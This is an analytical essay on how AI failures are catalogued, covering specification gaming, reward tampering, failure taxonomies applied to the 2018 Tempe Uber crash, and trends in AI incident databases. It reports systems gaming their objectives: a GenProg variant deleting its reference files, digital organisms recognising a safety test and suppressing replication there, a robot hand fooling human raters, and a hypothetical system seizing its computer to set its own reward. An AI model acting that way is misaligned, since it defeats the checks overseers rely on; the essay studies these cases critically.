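Two entries on her own list come close to being counterexamples. One is Eurisko's heuristic, which rewrote the records that determined its Worth. The other comes from GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving variants of them. In one experiment the fitness function compared each variant's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations many variants had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One variant had deleted the files, and with nothing left to compare against, the test gave every variant full marks.

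Krakovna could reply that neither system could choose its own score. Both only damaged something that the scoring depended on, each in one particular way that happened to improve its score. Still, the two cases support her explanation about limited actions better than her claim that there were no examples. A game-playing agent can only press buttons, whereas GenProg's variants were programs that could delete files, and eventually one deleted files that its score depended on.

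By April 2020 the term had become narrower. Krakovna and colleagues use "reward tampering" for cases where a system manipulates the objective as it exists in the world, whether as a function stored in a computer or as preferences in somebody's head. They imagine a traffic system meant to satisfy its users, which could earn high reward either by giving good directions or by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach. In a more extreme case, a very advanced system could take over the computer it runs on and set its own reward.

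They treat bugs in simulators separately, as false assumptions about the world that the agent exploits. The Qbert case would now belong in that category. The deleted files still count as tampering in the narrower sense, because those files were the researchers' record of what they wanted. Both cases count as tampering in the broader sense, which covers any exploitation of how the reward is computed.

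### When the objective is right

Krakovna's spreadsheet links to a separate list of examples of goal misgeneralisation, in which the designer rewards the right thing but the system learns to pursue something else that coincided with it in training. In a well-known case, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the far end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

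The easiest way to tell specification gaming from goal misgeneralization is to check the score while the system is misbehaving. In specification gaming the score is high, as it was for the boat, which outscored the human players. The agent that ran past the coin got no reward for it, so a designer who checked the reward would have seen that something was wrong.

Some cases can be classed either as gaming or as a failure to generalise. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which neural networks had to learn to tell food from poison. The researchers rewarded the networks correctly, but always alternated food and poison. The networks that evolved ignored nearly everything about the objects and did the opposite of whatever had last been rewarded. Krakovna's list includes this as a case of gaming, which makes sense if the choice of training environment is part of the specification, as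 Krakovna and colleagues hold. But the networks would have done badly if the order had been random, so one could also call this a failure to generalise from training.

### One loophole and fifty

Krakovna took the fifty examples as evidence that closing loopholes one at a time does not scale. She also saw them as a way to convey Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people or algorithms start to optimise it.

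The histories of individual cases partly support her. Krčah's first patch opened a new loophole. The computer scientist Charles Ofria needed three attempts to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. He first tested every mutant in an isolated environment and removed those that replicated faster than their parents, but the organisms evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop replicating there. He made the inputs random, but organisms then performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, and enough of them passed the test. He succeeded by tracking replication along each line of descent as the experiment ran. Physicists who used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon ended the collaboration after one patch. Their first result put all the atoms at the same point, and the result after the patch broke a different physical law.

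More sophisticated remedies have loopholes too. To prevent failures like the boat race, OpenAI suggested letting people give the agent feedback instead of relying on a written score. In a 2017 experiment with human feedback, people judged from video whether a simulated hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to grasp it.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) gives a mathematical argument for the same pessimism. It considers a true reward function, which expresses what the designer wants, and a proxy for it. The pair is hackable if some change in the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. If the agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random with fixed probabilities, every pair is hackable unless one of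 the functions is constant or both rank all policies identically. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If two non-constant linear functions don't increase in the same direction, there is always a direction that raises one and lowers the other.

That result is about which policies exist, and training may never reach the bad ones. It also depends on the agent having infinitely many policies to choose from. If the set is finite, there are always pairs of non-constant reward functions that cannot be hacked.

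The anecdotes also contain evidence against Krakovna. Most of the researchers did eventually close their loopholes, and Lehman and colleagues report that a better fitness function or a ban on certain behaviour eventually worked in every GenProg case. The researchers could try several times because they lost only time when a run failed. Rudner and Toner think that simple cases, such as a simulated robot exploiting a bug, usually come to light well before anyone deploys the system, but they worry more about slow and subtle ones. For example, a video recommender rewarded for keeping people watching may learn to show some of them extremist material. Krakovna's 62 entries come mostly from games, simulators and laboratories, and include no such recommender. People can submit only the loopholes they have noticed, so the list probably understates the subtle kind.

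Her claim is still better supported than Yampolskiy's forecast, mainly because it requires less of the list. His entries had to reflect how often and how badly AI systems failed each year, which a compiler working from press reports and social media contacts can't ensure. Krakovna's entries only had to be true and different from one another. If a few turn out to be wrong, as the superweapons did, dozens remain. Her spreadsheet is sorted alphabetically, from "Aircraft landing" to "World Models", rather than by date.

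Krakovna and colleagues predicted that gaming would probably become harder to deal with as systems became more capable. They argued that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that satisfies a slightly wrong objective, while a poorer algorithm may miss it and end up closer to what the designer wanted. This argument doesn't depend on how many failures are on the list or when they happened, and it doesn't address catastrophe.

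## How the failures were classified

Krakovna sorted her examples only by where the mistake lay. Hoping to predict and prevent failures, Yampolskiy and his co-authors proposed several more elaborate schemes between 2015 and 2021. These use different criteria, such as when a mistake arose, who was responsible for it or what surrounded the system at the time. The easiest way to compare the schemes is to apply each one to the same well-documented accident.

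### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system, and one operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

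The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system classified her as a vehicle. The classification then switched several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. After each switch, the system discarded her earlier positions and usually assumed that she was standing still. When it kept the same classification for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle would. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for jaywalkers.

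The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but then held back the brakes for a second. Uber had built in this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. The operator got no warning when the pause began. When it ended, avoiding Herzberg still required harder braking than the software allowed, and in that case the software was designed only to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually. The operator had been watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019). She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked after it.

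The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, and had cut the number of operators per car to one less than five months before the crash.

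Anyone who argues from a past failure to a future catastrophe needs to know how severe the harm was, how far it could have spread, and whether a more capable system would have done better or worse. The Uber test car crash in Tempe killed one person. Uber's other test cars presumably had the same flaws, but one car's crash could not cause the others to crash.

A more capable system would probably have helped. Uber told the NTSB that its later software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Even the old software had enough time to stop the car. The car was about 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before the impact, and it could have stopped in roughly 140 feet without exceeding Uber's limits on how hard and abruptly it could brake. The system failed to stop the car because it had predicted the wrong path for Herzberg.

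### Learning and performance

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker used the simplest scheme, which divides failures into mistakes during learning and mistakes during performance. Their examples of learning mistakes include the doubtful tank story, a program that paused a game to avoid losing, and one that repeatedly touched a football to get credit for possession. They said only that a system could fail during performance for a number of reasons, for which they cited other papers.

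This division could help a developer decide whether to retrain a system or to supervise it better. But many mistakes belong in both categories. For example, the software that labelled black people as gorillas made the mistake while performing, but the cause was a failure in learning.

Someone who considers only the moment of the Tempe crash would call it a performance mistake, but someone else could call it a learning mistake because the system had never learned to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle. Neither category covers the discarded tracking history or the one-second pause, which Uber's engineers chose deliberately. The categories are also not based on harm, so a lost game of Go and a death can get the same label.

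### Pathways to danger

A year before the timeline, Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) classified the ways an AI system can become dangerous. Its table has two rows, for systems that become dangerous before or after deployment, and four columns, for danger that arises on purpose, by mistake, from the environment or independently. "Environment" covers events such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory, and "independently" means that the system modified itself. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) points out that the table covers every pathway, regardless of its likelihood or the severity of the damage. *The AI risk repository* (2024) later based its own scheme on the table because of the table's simplicity.

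The Tempe crash belongs in the "by mistake" column, but whether it goes in the row for before or after deployment depends on whether a prototype on a public road counts as deployed. The rows overlap even for a finished product, because Yampolskiy puts design mistakes before deployment and undetected design mistakes after it. He acknowledges that most of the problems could go in several categories, and says he placed each where it was most likely to occur.

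### Causes and kinds of bias

In the 2018 version of the timeline, Yampolskiy added a list of common causes, including unrepresentative training data, a lack of tests for rare or extreme conditions, and letting users control what a system learns from. A developer could use the list as a checklist, but it works less well as a classification because one failure usually has several causes. For the Tempe crash, a coder could correctly choose inadequate testing, a design mistake or an inability to cope with unusual situations.

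He also borrowed a division of bias that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 1996. Preexisting bias comes from society and its institutions, technical bias comes from the limitations of hardware or software, and emergent bias appears once people are using the system, for instance because social standards have changed. These categories fit the timeline's entries on racism better than a car crash. One coder might call the Uber crash a case of preexisting bias because the software reflected traffic law's assumption that people cross at crosswalks. Another might call the software's failure to allow for jaywalkers a technical bias, and a third might not call it bias at all, because Friedman and Nissenbaum used the word only for systematic and unfair discrimination.

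The causes and kinds of bias describe the origin of a failure but don't record how much harm it did or could have done. They help a little in judging whether a more capable system would avoid the failure, since such a system might handle unusual situations better but would still inherit the prejudices in its data.

### Scott and Yampolskiy's codes

Scott and Yampolskiy rejected an older list of computer risks by Peter Neumann because it covered hardware faults and went into too little detail about software. Their own scheme has four dimensions.

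| Dimension | Codes |
|---|---|
| Consequences for individuals | CIP physical, CIM mental, CIE emotional, CIF financial |
| Consequences for corporations | CCF financial, CCC cultural |
| Consequences for communities | CYF financial, CYS social, CYC cultural |
| Agency | AA accidental, AN negligent, AI intentional, AM malicious |
| Preventability | PT trivial, PS with some difficulty, PD with great difficulty, PU unpreventable |
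| Lifecycle stage | LC concept, LD design, LE development, LT testing, LO operation, LG decommissioning |

An accidental failure is one that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. A negligent failure is one that somebody could have foreseen but did not. An intentional failure is deliberate but not malicious. The lifecycle stage is the stage at which the failure entered the product. A failure can have several codes in the same dimension.

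Scott and Yampolskiy coded the Tempe crash as CIP, AN, PS, LT, meaning that it physically harmed an individual, resulted from negligence, could have been prevented with some difficulty, and came from the testing stage. They relied on a May 2018 press report and wrote that the car had dismissed the pedestrian as a false alarm. The NTSB published a fuller account a few months after their paper, and that account makes three of the four codes debatable.

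"Negligent" is a poor fit, because the NTSB found that Uber had anticipated the risk from its system's limitations and managed it badly. "Intentional" is arguable, because Uber deliberately added the one-second pause for a smoother ride, but it did not deliberately cause a crash. The scheme has no code for a risk that someone foresaw and accepted, which is common when a company tests an unfinished product in public.

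How preventable the crash was depends on whose actions the coder considers. The operator could have prevented it by looking up, and the NTSB thinks she would probably have had enough time. Uber could have kept a second operator in the car or left the Volvo's emergency braking on. These measures were easy, which would make the crash trivially preventable. Building a system that correctly predicts the path of a person with a bicycle at night was harder, and a coder considering only the software could reasonably choose "with great difficulty".

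The lifecycle code, LT, is the weakest of the three. The crash happened during testing, but Uber introduced the flaws earlier, when it designed a system that discarded tracking history and made no allowance for jaywalkers. By Scott and Yampolskiy's definition of the dimension, the code should be LD, for design. Perhaps they chose LT because better testing would have exposed the flaws.

Scott and Yampolskiy concede that coding agency and preventability is unavoidably subjective, but some of their combinations are still hard to interpret. For example, they classify Siri's mistake about the ambulance as accidental but preventable with only some difficulty. It is unclear how Apple could have prevented something that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, unless "preventable" means preventable in hindsight.

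Attempts to classify failures by malice have also produced errors. In 2021 Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents then in the AI Incident Database and found some malicious intent in eight. In two of these, they thought the AI itself could be regarded as the malicious agent. One involved bots that kept reverting each other's edits on Wikipedia. The other involved a video game AI, evidently the one in Elite Dangerous, that they said had exploited a bug to overpower players, but it had not exploited anything.

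The consequence code for Tempe is uncontroversial but conveys very little. Scott and Yampolskiy gave the same four codes to an Amazon warehouse robot that punctured a container of bear spray. They define physical consequences as ranging from inconvenience to loss of life. The code also doesn't record how many people the failure harmed. "Individuals" refers to the type of group at which the failure was aimed and can mean anyone from one person to the whole human race, so the physical consequence would still be CIP if an AI killed everybody.

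They do consider severity and scale elsewhere in the paper, in a chart of future scenarios that runs from autonomous weapons through mass unemployment to machines that copy themselves. They describe the positions on the chart as qualitative assessments. They didn't place the past failures on the same chart, so a reader cannot see how a crash like the one at Tempe compares in severity and scale with the scenarios they fear.

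Scott and Yampolskiy write that genetic algorithms break rules so inventively that they "check every category of failure classification", and that this suggests a path towards unbounded risk. Their examples include Sims's falling creatures and a program that won at noughts and crosses by requesting moves so far away that its opponents' software crashed. But none of these examples harmed a community, arose from malice or involved decommissioning a product. Even if a kind of system did appear in every category, this would show that the categories don't distinguish between its failures, not that the harm has no limit.

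### The system around the AI

In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Robert Williams and Yampolskiy wanted to rate systems before they fail. They looked at the properties of the larger system instead of searching for a single root cause, and they adapted much of their method from research on industrial accidents.

The analyst first lists the targets, the things the AI's output can affect. To estimate whether people could intervene in time, the analyst rates the delay before an output takes effect, how well people can observe what is happening inside the system, how much attention they pay to it, and how easily they can correct it. For each target, the analyst then estimates the maximum damage by imagining that a human adversary had taken control.

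Two further pairs of ratings go into lookup tables. Coupling (how tightly the AI is connected to other components) and the complexity of the interactions give the risk of accidents, from low to catastrophic. The energy in the system and the knowledge gap (how far the use of a technology is ahead of people's understanding of it) give the amount of damage and the likely victims: operators, users, bystanders or people in future generations.

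Williams and Yampolskiy applied their method to a Roomba, Tay and HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It also fits the Tempe car. The delay was a fraction of a second. The operator couldn't see that the system had recognised an emergency and was suppressing braking. Her job required constant attention, but she gave little. Correction was easy, because steering or braking immediately returned control to her.

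Williams and Yampolskiy recommend a monitoring protocol for systems with short delays and poor attention. They recommend human oversight and conventional safeguards that don't use AI for targets that could do great damage. Uber had neglected to supervise its operators and had switched off the Volvo's conventional safeguards. An analyst who had applied the method honestly before March 2018 would probably have noticed both problems, so the method is more useful for prevention than any of the codes for past failures.

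Careful analysts could still disagree about the ratings. The method counts transport as a medium-energy system. If the knowledge gap is also rated medium, the lookup table gives moderate damage to bystanders, which is roughly what happened. But analysts could equally well rate the knowledge gap as high for an experimental driving system on a public road, and the table then gives high damage that reaches future generations, which makes no sense for a car crash.

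The estimates of maximum damage come closer than anything in the other schemes to recording how far harm could have spread, but they are limited by what the analyst can imagine. Williams and Yampolskiy put the maximum damage from a Roomba's movements at $200. They add in a footnote that a similar robot vacuum had since become tangled in the hair of someone asleep on the floor, which was worse than they had thought possible. The news article they cite for this dates from 2015, six years before their paper.

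The tables can also make a failure seem more serious than it was. Tay's accident risk is listed as catastrophic because it was tightly coupled to a complex social network, although the greatest damage imagined was to Microsoft's reputation. "Catastrophic" in that table means that a chain of interactions could get badly out of control, not that it would be a disaster for society.

Williams and Yampolskiy also rate the AI itself on its autonomy, the complexity of its goals, its potential to escape confinement and its resemblance to a human. The top level of all four scales stands for general AI. Their scheme therefore treats danger as growing with capability, and an analyst using it cannot record that better software would have saved Herzberg.

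The scheme does account for one way better automation can cause harm. Williams and Yampolskiy note that people pay less attention as a system becomes more automated, and the NTSB considered the Uber operator's distraction a typical effect of this. If Uber's software had been better but still imperfect, it might have needed help less often, and the operator might have been even less attentive when it did.

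### Products that did not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, asked whether the products worked at all, which the other schemes mostly take for granted. They started with more than 800 cases from a repository partly compiled by journalists. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which technology presented as AI, machine learning or data-driven had caused harm by failing. They tagged each case with a cause and merged the tags into four groups over a series of meetings.

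- In impossible tasks, no system could succeed, because the task makes no sense or the necessary data will never exist. An example is software that claims to recognise criminality from a person's face.
- Engineering failures come from the design, the implementation or missing safety features. For a formula that set the limits of disabled people's Medicaid support, Idaho had to throw out two-thirds of its records because of errors.
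- Post-deployment failures appear when a system meets conditions, attackers or uses for which its developers had not prepared it.
- Communication failures are false or exaggerated claims about what a product can do. ScaleFactor, a start-up, claimed that its software could replace accountants, while dozens of human accountants did most of the work.

Raji and colleagues count only harm that results from the technology not working, which excludes some of the cases Scott and Yampolskiy list. Scott and Yampolskiy count Chinese censorship software as a failure because many Western observers would consider its consequences harmful, though they admit it has exactly its intended effect. Their own definition of failure requires that a system not perform its expected function. Applied consistently, that definition would also exclude the censorship software.

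Raji and colleagues put the Tempe crash under missing safety features, together with a fatal Tesla crash and a smoke detector that users could accidentally switch off with a wave of the hand. The NTSB gave only the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor, though Raji and colleagues say it named the lack of safety measures among the probable causes. Their category still fits the NTSB report, which emphasizes that an unfinished system's limitations are dangerous to the extent that nothing else makes up for them. A coder who gave more weight to the missing provision for jaywalkers would choose design failure, and one who thought Uber had not prepared for a pedestrian in that place could choose an unanticipated interaction.

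The taxonomy doesn't record severity or spread. For example, the smoke detector and the fatal crashes are in the same subcategory. Some of the introductory examples do show how far an unremarkable failure can spread. A Michigan program, for instance, falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment fraud. That number depended on how many people the state had used the program on.

The categories are more informative about capability than the others. No improvement to the AI will help if a task is impossible. If a product lacks safety features, better software may reduce emergencies, but an alarm, a second operator or a working appeals process can prevent harm without any improvement in the AI. After the Tempe crash, Uber both improved its software and made the Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available while the system was driving.

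Raji and colleagues used the cases to criticise fears about future AI. They argued that worrying about an AI too intelligent to control is extremely premature, because it assumes the industry can get its systems to carry out any clearly stated objective. Their judgement was about products on sale up to 2021 and does not show that later systems will work as poorly. The approach was still in use in 2024, when the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* included a taxonomy of functionality problems and noted that products based on general-purpose AI may be no different from other products in this respect.

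The argument also confuses two meanings of "work": being good at pursuing an objective, and having the objective that people wanted. OpenAI's boat scored more points than people did but failed to finish races. Raji and colleagues would presumably call this a design failure, while someone worried about losing control of AI would call it a small example of a system that worked too well. Both descriptions are accurate. Incompetent products, such as the Michigan program, support Raji and colleagues' criticism, but the boat does not, because a better learning algorithm would only have scored more points in the lagoon.

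## The argument from a rising trend

Krakovna could have sorted her examples in any order, but Yampolskiy's forecast of worsening failures depends on the dates. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker wrote that their timeline "has an exponential trend". The argument from that trend, set out in steps, is:

1. The number of failures on the timeline grows exponentially.
2. The growth happened in the world, and is not an effect of how people recorded the failures.
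3. Failures become more severe as they become more frequent and as the systems become more capable.
4. Therefore, far worse failures are coming.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker offered the trend as evidence that things were already getting worse, though they did not set out the argument in this form. Their case for catastrophe relies at least as much on what general AI would be like.

### Ten entries in two years

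Exponential growth means multiplying by the same factor in every period of equal length. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker did not draw a chart or estimate that factor, so the dates are the only evidence for exponential growth. The 2016 timeline has one entry from the 1950s, two from the 1980s and thirteen from 2010 onwards, ten of them from 2015 and 2016. It has none from the 1960s, 1970s, 1990s or 2000s. With so few entries, exponential growth could leave several decades empty by chance, but so could almost any growth pattern that ends high.

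The timeline has only two entries for 1960 to 2009, both from the 1980s. The version that Yampolskiy published in 2018 has nine for the same period because he had searched more thoroughly. He also added more entries for recent years, so the number of entries still rises towards the present, but how steeply it rises depends on how well the compiler searched each decade. The social media contacts who supplied examples for the 2016 list were also much more likely to remember failures from 2016 than from 1975.

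The cases missing from the 2016 list include an early example of software that judged people unfairly by race. In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that St George's, a London medical school, had screened applicants with a program that marked down women and people with non-European names. The program's author had designed it to imitate the school's human selectors. Under the first-occurrence rule, this case would have affected the list's only entry of this kind, the reoffending software dated 2016.

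In the 2018 version, Yampolskiy suggested that the timeline also reflects AI winters, the periods in the mid-1970s and around 1990 when funders lost interest in AI. That could explain part of the gap between 1959 and 1982. It is a poor explanation for the 27 years between the Soviet false alarm and the flash crash, when Deep Blue beat the world chess champion and banks began to read cheques with neural networks. Spam filters and satellite navigation also became common then, but the timeline includes none of their mistakes. A loss of funding need not reduce failures much, since people keep using the systems they already have.

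### Three histories with the same curve

The number of failures that a compiler lists for a given year is the product of three quantities:

*R* = *N* × *p* × *r*

Here *N* is the number of AI systems in use, *p* is the average number of failures per system in a year, and *r* is the fraction of failures that gets onto the list. If one of these doubles every year and the others stay the same, *R* doubles every year. In each of the table's three invented histories, one quantity doubles every year from 2010 to 2016.

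| What changes | Systems in use | Failures per 1,000 systems | Fraction listed | Entries per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More systems | 1,000 → 64,000 | 1 → 1 | all → all | 1 → 64 |
| More dangerous systems | 1,000 → 1,000 | 1 → 64 | all → all | 1 → 64 |
| Better recording | 64,000 → 64,000 | 1 → 1 | 1 in 64 → all | 1 → 64 |

In every case the list has 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and then 64 entries, so we can't tell from the curve which history is true. Systems become more likely to fail in only one of these histories. A list can grow even while the technology improves. If each year the number of systems doubles and the failure rate per system falls by a fifth, the number of entries rises by 60 per cent a year, because 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

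The growth still does harm, because the number of failures is *N* × *p*, and a low rate per system does not help the people affected. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker therefore made a fairly safe prediction when they said failures would become more frequent, since that only required the use of AI to grow faster than its reliability. It is harder to infer a catastrophe from this trend, because many small failures do not add up to one from which nobody recovers.

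### What first occurrences measure

The first-occurrence rule changes what the list measures. Suppose there are *K* kinds of failure, and that by year *t* each kind has happened Λ(*t*) times on average. If the failures occur independently and at random, the expected number of kinds that have happened at least once is

*K*(1 − e<sup>−Λ(*t*)</sup>).

This number levels off at *K*, however often the failures recur. A list of first occurrences can keep growing for long only if new kinds of failure keep appearing or its compiler splits the old kinds into narrower ones.

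New kinds of failure appear mostly when companies give AI new jobs, and many of the entries come soon after a product launch. Google released its Photos app in May 2015, and a user complained about the gorilla labels roughly a month later. YouTube Kids came out in February 2015, and by May the press had reported inappropriate videos on it. Tay misbehaved within a day of its release. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's rule is that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail at it, so every new X should produce one entry. Their predictions follow the same pattern, and include joke-writing software that isn't funny and a Mars robot that falls into a crater.

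The timeline partly measures how quickly companies found new uses for AI, and that pace increased around 2015. It would look the same if every product became perfectly reliable a month after its launch.

### Incident counts since 2020

The AI Incident Database is better evidence than the timelines, because human editors check each submission against a written definition and do not limit the database to first occurrences. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the database recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 per cent. At that pace, the annual number doubles about every 19 months. It had stayed below 100 until 2022.

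TechRound (2026) reports a different count from the same database: an analysis by the news site Cybernews found 346 incidents for 2025. The counts may differ because they were made on different dates, since editors keep adding older cases. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the figures for past years change too.

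The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), collects incidents automatically from news in many languages. Stanford HAI gives a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326. The monitor found more incidents in that one month than the editors of the AI Incident Database recorded for the whole of 2025. Its running total was about 19,565 in early December 2026, but this includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not done so. One recent hazard is a dispute between SpaceX and its creditors over sending AI chips into space.

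The AI Incident Database has continued to grow. One of its editors, Daniel Atherton, publishes a summary of the new entries every three months. The *AI Incident Roundup* for August to October 2025 covered 101 entry numbers (Atherton, 2025), and the next roundup covered 108 (Atherton, 2026). For May to July 2026 there were 148. By mid-November the newest entry on the database's front page was number 1828, 210 higher than the last one in the May to July batch.

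These are the dates when editors added the entries, and the events may be years older. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo led him to work backwards through earlier local press coverage. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo. An increase that comes from an editor reading more of the Kosovo press does not show that AI became more dangerous. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

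Editors also have limited time. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, writes that the database has always operated on a tight budget and that people curate its entries by hand. A grant or a resignation could therefore change how many incidents it records the next year. Atherton told Time magazine that the rise is partly due to greater media scrutiny of AI, and he thinks that all reporting covers only a fraction of the harm people experience (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). If that fraction is small but growing, the curve would exaggerate the growth in harm and understate the total.

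### Harm per use

To find out whether AI is becoming more dangerous, we have to divide the harm by some measure of use. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at the American standards institute NIST, compares this with measuring car safety per mile travelled. He says self-driving cars are getting safer per mile while companies put more of them on the road, so the number of crashes could rise or fall, but he gives no figures.

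Recorded incidents rose by 55 per cent between 2024 and 2025, but incidents per unit of use may have risen or fallen, depending on how much the use of AI grew. If use doubled and editors caught the same fraction of incidents in both years, incidents per unit of use fell by 22 per cent, since 1.55 / 2 is about 0.78. If use grew by only a quarter, they rose by 24 per cent. No agreed unit of use covers a chatbot conversation, a robotaxi ride and a facial recognition search.

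Two measures partly substitute for a count of incidents relative to AI use, and neither shows a sharp deterioration. The OECD notes that incidents have declined as a share of all AI news. This compares incidents with press attention rather than use, but it suggests that journalists are not devoting a growing share of their AI coverage to disasters. The other measure is a survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, in which 8 per cent of organisations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that had any, the share with three to five rose from 30 to 50 per cent, and the share with one or two fell from 42 to 29 per cent. But the remaining group, which presumably includes the organisations with more than five, also shrank, from 28 to 21 per cent, so the figures do not show a clear increase. The survey also left out China and relied on what companies were willing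 to admit.

Incidents also vary in how much harm they involve. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* proposes the concept of a "variant" because some machine learning systems produce many similar incidents. Booth cites an estimate that in the weeks after an update in late December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. A database that recorded all of these images as a single incident would give them the same weight in its annual count as one lawyer's invented citation.

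### How severe the incidents are

The 2016 timeline gives little evidence that failures get worse over time. Its entry with the greatest potential for harm is the Soviet false alarm of 1983, and one of its entries for 2016 is a lost game of Go. The incident databases are more useful for this question because researchers have tried to score the harm the incidents caused.

In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, a language model reads the reports on each entry in the AI Incident Database and rates ten types of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The number of incidents with moderate or high scores for several types of harm has risen every year since 2012 and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. Booth reports that the total number of incidents rose by about 50 per cent a year over that period, so the more serious incidents became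 a larger share of the total. The MIT AI Risk Repository also found a sharp rise in 2024 in severe incidents that exposed more than a million people to risk.

This is the best evidence I could give for the claim that severity grows with frequency, though there are two difficulties with it. A product with more users exposes more people each time it fails, so the rise in incidents affecting millions may reflect the reach of the products more than their capability. The scores are also shaky. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two human reviewers independently rated the same ten incidents, and the researchers compared their severity scores using quadratic weighted kappa:

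κ = 1 − Σ*w<sub>ij</sub>O<sub>ij</sub>* / Σ*w<sub>ij</sub>E<sub>ij</sub>*

*O<sub>ij</sub>* is how often one reviewer chose score *i* and the other chose *j*, and *E<sub>ij</sub>* is how often that would happen by chance. The weight *w<sub>ij</sub>* grows with the square of the distance between the scores, so a disagreement between 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 1 and 2. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The reviewers got 0.31, which the researchers call only "fair". Several language models matched or beat that figure when the researchers compared their scores with the reviewers' agreed scores, but 0.31 is a low standard, and an uncertain one because it comes from ten incidents. The researchers plan a larger study and a new classification of the whole database.

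The kinds of incident have changed as well. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the proportion that people caused intentionally has risen every year since 2021, and the proportion due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for about half of all reported incidents. Booth found that reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. Much of the growth since then therefore comes from incidents that the 2016 timeline would have excluded because people caused them intentionally.

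Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also predicted that malicious incidents would become more frequent and more severe, and the number of reports did rise. Booth notes that the wave of deepfake incidents coincided with rapid improvements in the quality and accessibility of the technology. Here, more capable systems led to more harm because they worked as their users intended, as when a scammer's fake video convinces a victim. These incidents support the forecast more than the method, because a list of systems that failed at their tasks is an odd basis for predicting harm from systems that succeed.

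### Small accidents and large ones

Even a reliable rise in moderate harm would not show that moderate harm predicts catastrophe. Industrial safety has a famous theory that it does. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers insurance company, claimed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that of 330 accidents of the same kind, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Many managers concluded that preventing minor accidents would reduce major ones in proportion. By the same reasoning, a rising number of small AI failures would be a warning of a large one.

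Heinrich's critics doubt both the figures and the conclusion. The safety engineer Fred Manuele, who reviewed Heinrich's work in 2011, pointed out that nobody could check the original records. A single ratio is also unlikely to hold for every kind of danger. A fall from a high roof is rarely harmless, while someone who handles paper all day may get thousands of cuts and never a serious one. American injury rates haven't kept to a fixed ratio either. Between 2009 and 2019 the rate of recorded injuries and illnesses in private industry fell by about a fifth, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but the rate of fatal injuries at work was 3.5 per 100,000 full-time workers in both years.

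Heinrich did restrict his ratio to accidents of the same kind, a sensible limit that his followers often forgot. A robotaxi that brakes too late for a cyclist belongs in the same group as one that kills a pedestrian, so a count of late-braking incidents might well help predict pedestrian deaths. Fake celebrity advertisements and legal citations invented by chatbots don't belong in that group. The total of 362 incidents for 2025 mixes all of these, so no ratio applied to it could predict a catastrophe.

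The explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City shows that the number of minor accidents can be reassuring right up to a disaster. On 23 March 2005, workers overfilled a processing tower with flammable liquid while restarting it. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and caught fire, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. In 2004 the refinery had the lowest injury rate in its history, according to the US Chemical Safety Board, although three workers died there that year. An independent panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken its good record on personal injuries for evidence that its industrial processes were safe.

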